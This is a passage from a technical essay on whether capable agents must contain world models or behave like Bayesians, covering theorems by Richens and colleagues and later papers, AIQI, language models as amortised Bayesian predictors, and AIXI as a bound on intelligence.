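An optimal agent changes its choice between k = 29 and k = 30, so P must be close to 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the agent only has to succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent, so it may choose wrongly when the two options have similar chances of success. But at k = 27 the wrong choice would give it a 0.30 chance of success instead of 0.70, which is less than half, so it must choose correctly, as it must at k = 32. Even this mediocre agent's choices therefore reveal P to within a few hundredths.

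Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents", meaning that an agent cannot learn to achieve many long-horizon goals without also learning a model of its environment. They also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next state. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

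This result tells us more about an agent than the complete class theorem does. As Richens and colleagues point out, one might use a theorem like Savage's to attribute beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, whereas their theorem recovers the true probabilities. But it doesn't show that the agent is Bayesian, because the agent could have learned the probabilities by counting how often each transition occurred. The theorem applies to its policy once it has learned them. Richens and colleagues also caution that finding the model encoded in the policy doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan. The environment also contains no traps, because every state is reachable from every other.

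### How much competence the theorems need

Several papers from 2026 examine the premise about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they only partly observe. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ < 1/2, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough.

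In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents meet the condition at all. They consider suboptimal deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. For any δ below 1, such an agent fails the condition at some depth, because small faults compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best policy to achieve some subgoal is only 37% as likely to achieve it 100 times in a row.

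This does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which concerns a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. It does undermine the idea that an imperfect agent must have an arbitrarily accurate model because n can be as large as we like. Lu and colleagues instead test an agent on one transition at a time. If it passes, their bound on the error is

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

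For n = 50, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.3, this is about 0.023. The agent may know nothing about other transitions. However, the test compares the agent's choices with the true value of P, so the tester must already know P.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan only with a limited set of actions. An agent that is competent with those actions must have a model of their effects, but it need not model everything else in the environment.

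Agents with a single reward function reveal still less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing an optimal deterministic policy. With n states and m actions, the observer learns n log₂ m bits for any reward function that isn't constant. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, although a complete description of the environment would require 1,900 separate probabilities. The calculation assumes the observer starts with a uniform prior over the possible dynamics, so even a measure of how much an agent knows can depend on a prior.

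### What an agent must remember

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant. When something is hidden, the agent has to infer it from its history, which is closer to what a Bayesian reasoner does.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several domains it is in. Suppose two domains contain the same fork but require different turns, and a wrong turn reduces the agent's value from there on by at least g. If every good policy is certain to reach the fork at step t, the agent's overall shortfall can be less than γ^t · g/2 in both domains only if its memory at the fork tends to differ between them. The proof does not assume Bayesian updating. A single stored bit may be enough, for instance if the agent passed a red sign in one domain and a blue sign in the other.

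The theorem describes what a near-optimal agent must remember, but such an agent may not exist. In Kosoy's trap example, the fork comes at the first step, before the agent has seen anything, so its memory must be the same in both environments. With g = 1 and t = 0, every policy falls short of optimal by at least 1/2 in one of them.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to showing that a capable agent must behave like a Bayesian. In this setting, the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose the event has probability p, let m be the distance between p and 1/2, and let q be the probability that the agent bets on the less likely outcome. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is

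q · 4m/(1 + 2m)

If p is 0.9, a regret of 0.01 means the agent bets on the wrong side only about 1% of the time. If p is 0.51, the agent can bet on the wrong side about a quarter of the time with the same regret, because the wrong side is almost as likely to win. Nayebi assumes only that the average regret is low, so the agent may do badly on some bets.

However, these bets do not reveal the agent's probabilities, because a perfect bettor makes the same bet whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

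Bayes's rule, applied to the true initial distribution of the hidden state, gives the correct probability of an event after a given history. An agent with low regret on enough lottery bets must therefore act, for the most part, on nearly the same probabilities as a Bayesian whose prior is that distribution. This is a much stronger requirement than being Bayes-optimal for some prior, but the prior comes from the premise, because the problem specifies the initial distribution. The tester also chooses the histories and bets over which regret is averaged, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

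### Optimal agents without a world model

AIQI has no model of its environment but still comes within any chosen ε of strong asymptotic optimality. This is compatible with the claim that general agents need a world model, because the two results concern different tasks. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that must be ready to pursue many goals, whereas AIQI has one reward signal and predicts only its own future reward. If an action might lead to either of two rooms, and both give the same reward from then on, AIQI doesn't need to know which room it will enter, but an agent that may be instructed to go to one of them does.

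AIQI still uses Bayesian prediction for its return. Kim and Lee also prove that it is asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal, meaning that its value in the mixture environment that defines AIXI eventually comes within ε of the highest possible. So an agent can approach Bayes-optimal performance without computing the posterior over environments that AIXI uses.

Other agents do well without computing a posterior. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent uses a fixed list of environments, and UCBVI adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. These agents are evidence against the claim that a capable agent must compute posterior probabilities, though their designers still have to choose the order of the list and the size of the bonus.

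### Predictors that learn a prior from their training data

Modern AI systems are better evidence that capable systems may come to resemble Bayesians, for reasons that have little to do with dominance. Developers train large language models to predict the next piece of text and measure the errors with log loss. If the training data come from many sources, the best possible predictor is a Bayesian mixture of those sources.

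To see why, let w(ν) be the share of training sequences that come from source ν, and let ξ be the mixture with these weights. For any predictor ρ, the average log loss is

E[−log₂ ρ(x)] = E[−log₂ ξ(x)] + D(ξ, ρ)

where the averages run over training sequences x. The last term, the relative entropy, is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ does. Reducing the average loss therefore pushes a predictor towards ξ. Nobody has to program Bayes's rule into it, and the training shares act as the prior.

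Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. After one head, the best predictor gives another head a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If only 5% of the sequences came from the 70% coin, the best predictor would give another head a probability of about 0.34.

Researchers call such a system an amortised Bayesian predictor, because training performs inference in advance and stores the result in the network's weights. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 result that this method could in principle extend to universal prediction. They suggest that training a very large model on internet text can be seen as an approximation to universal compression that improves with scale. They also cite AIQI as evidence that a sufficiently good predictor could provide most of the capability of an agent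 like AIXI. A developer would then add explicit planning, though Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained with rewards already learn to plan implicitly.

This argument concerns the ideal result of training, which actual networks only approximate. Genewein and colleagues say the case is neither complete nor conclusive, and list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the practical weaknesses of current models.

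The learned prior also need not be universal. A perfect predictor trained on the two coins has no hypothesis for a fair coin. If a fair coin lands heads 12 times in 20 flips, the predictor gives the next head a probability of about 0.69. With more flips, its forecast will keep swinging between values near 0.3 and 0.7 and never settle on 0.5.

The training shares can also determine whether an agent explores. Suppose developers train an agent on the two-action example with γ = 0.9, and only 5% of the training environments are ν₁. The policy with the highest average reward never tries the new action, because 5% is below the threshold of 1/11 (about 9%). If the developers raise the share to 10%, the best policy tries the new action at once. The prior is still a choice, but the developers make it through the data they collect and can change it by collecting different data.

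### AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to set an upper limit on what superintelligent systems could achieve, because no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Extrapolating from current systems gives an estimate from below, but future systems may differ greatly from them. Genewein and colleagues also describe AIXI's method of prediction as the most data-efficient on average over all computable environments.

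Both statements are about averages, so neither limits what a system can achieve in the actual world. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.08 on ν₁, trying the new action lowers an agent's average value from 0.5 to 0.494 but doubles its reward if the environment is ν₁. Similarly, a system that learned from data about our world could do better in it than AIXI with a poorly chosen reference machine.

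For the same reason, the bound does not imply that AI systems will become more like AIXI as they improve. A system can become more capable in our world while its average performance over all computable environments falls, if the prior gives little weight to the environments where it improves. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this average is not the relevant measure for building systems that are useful in our world. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady improvements in intelligence.

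If the choice of reference machine matters in practice, one suggestion is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. The designer would then need to decide which sources are interesting and how much data to take from each.
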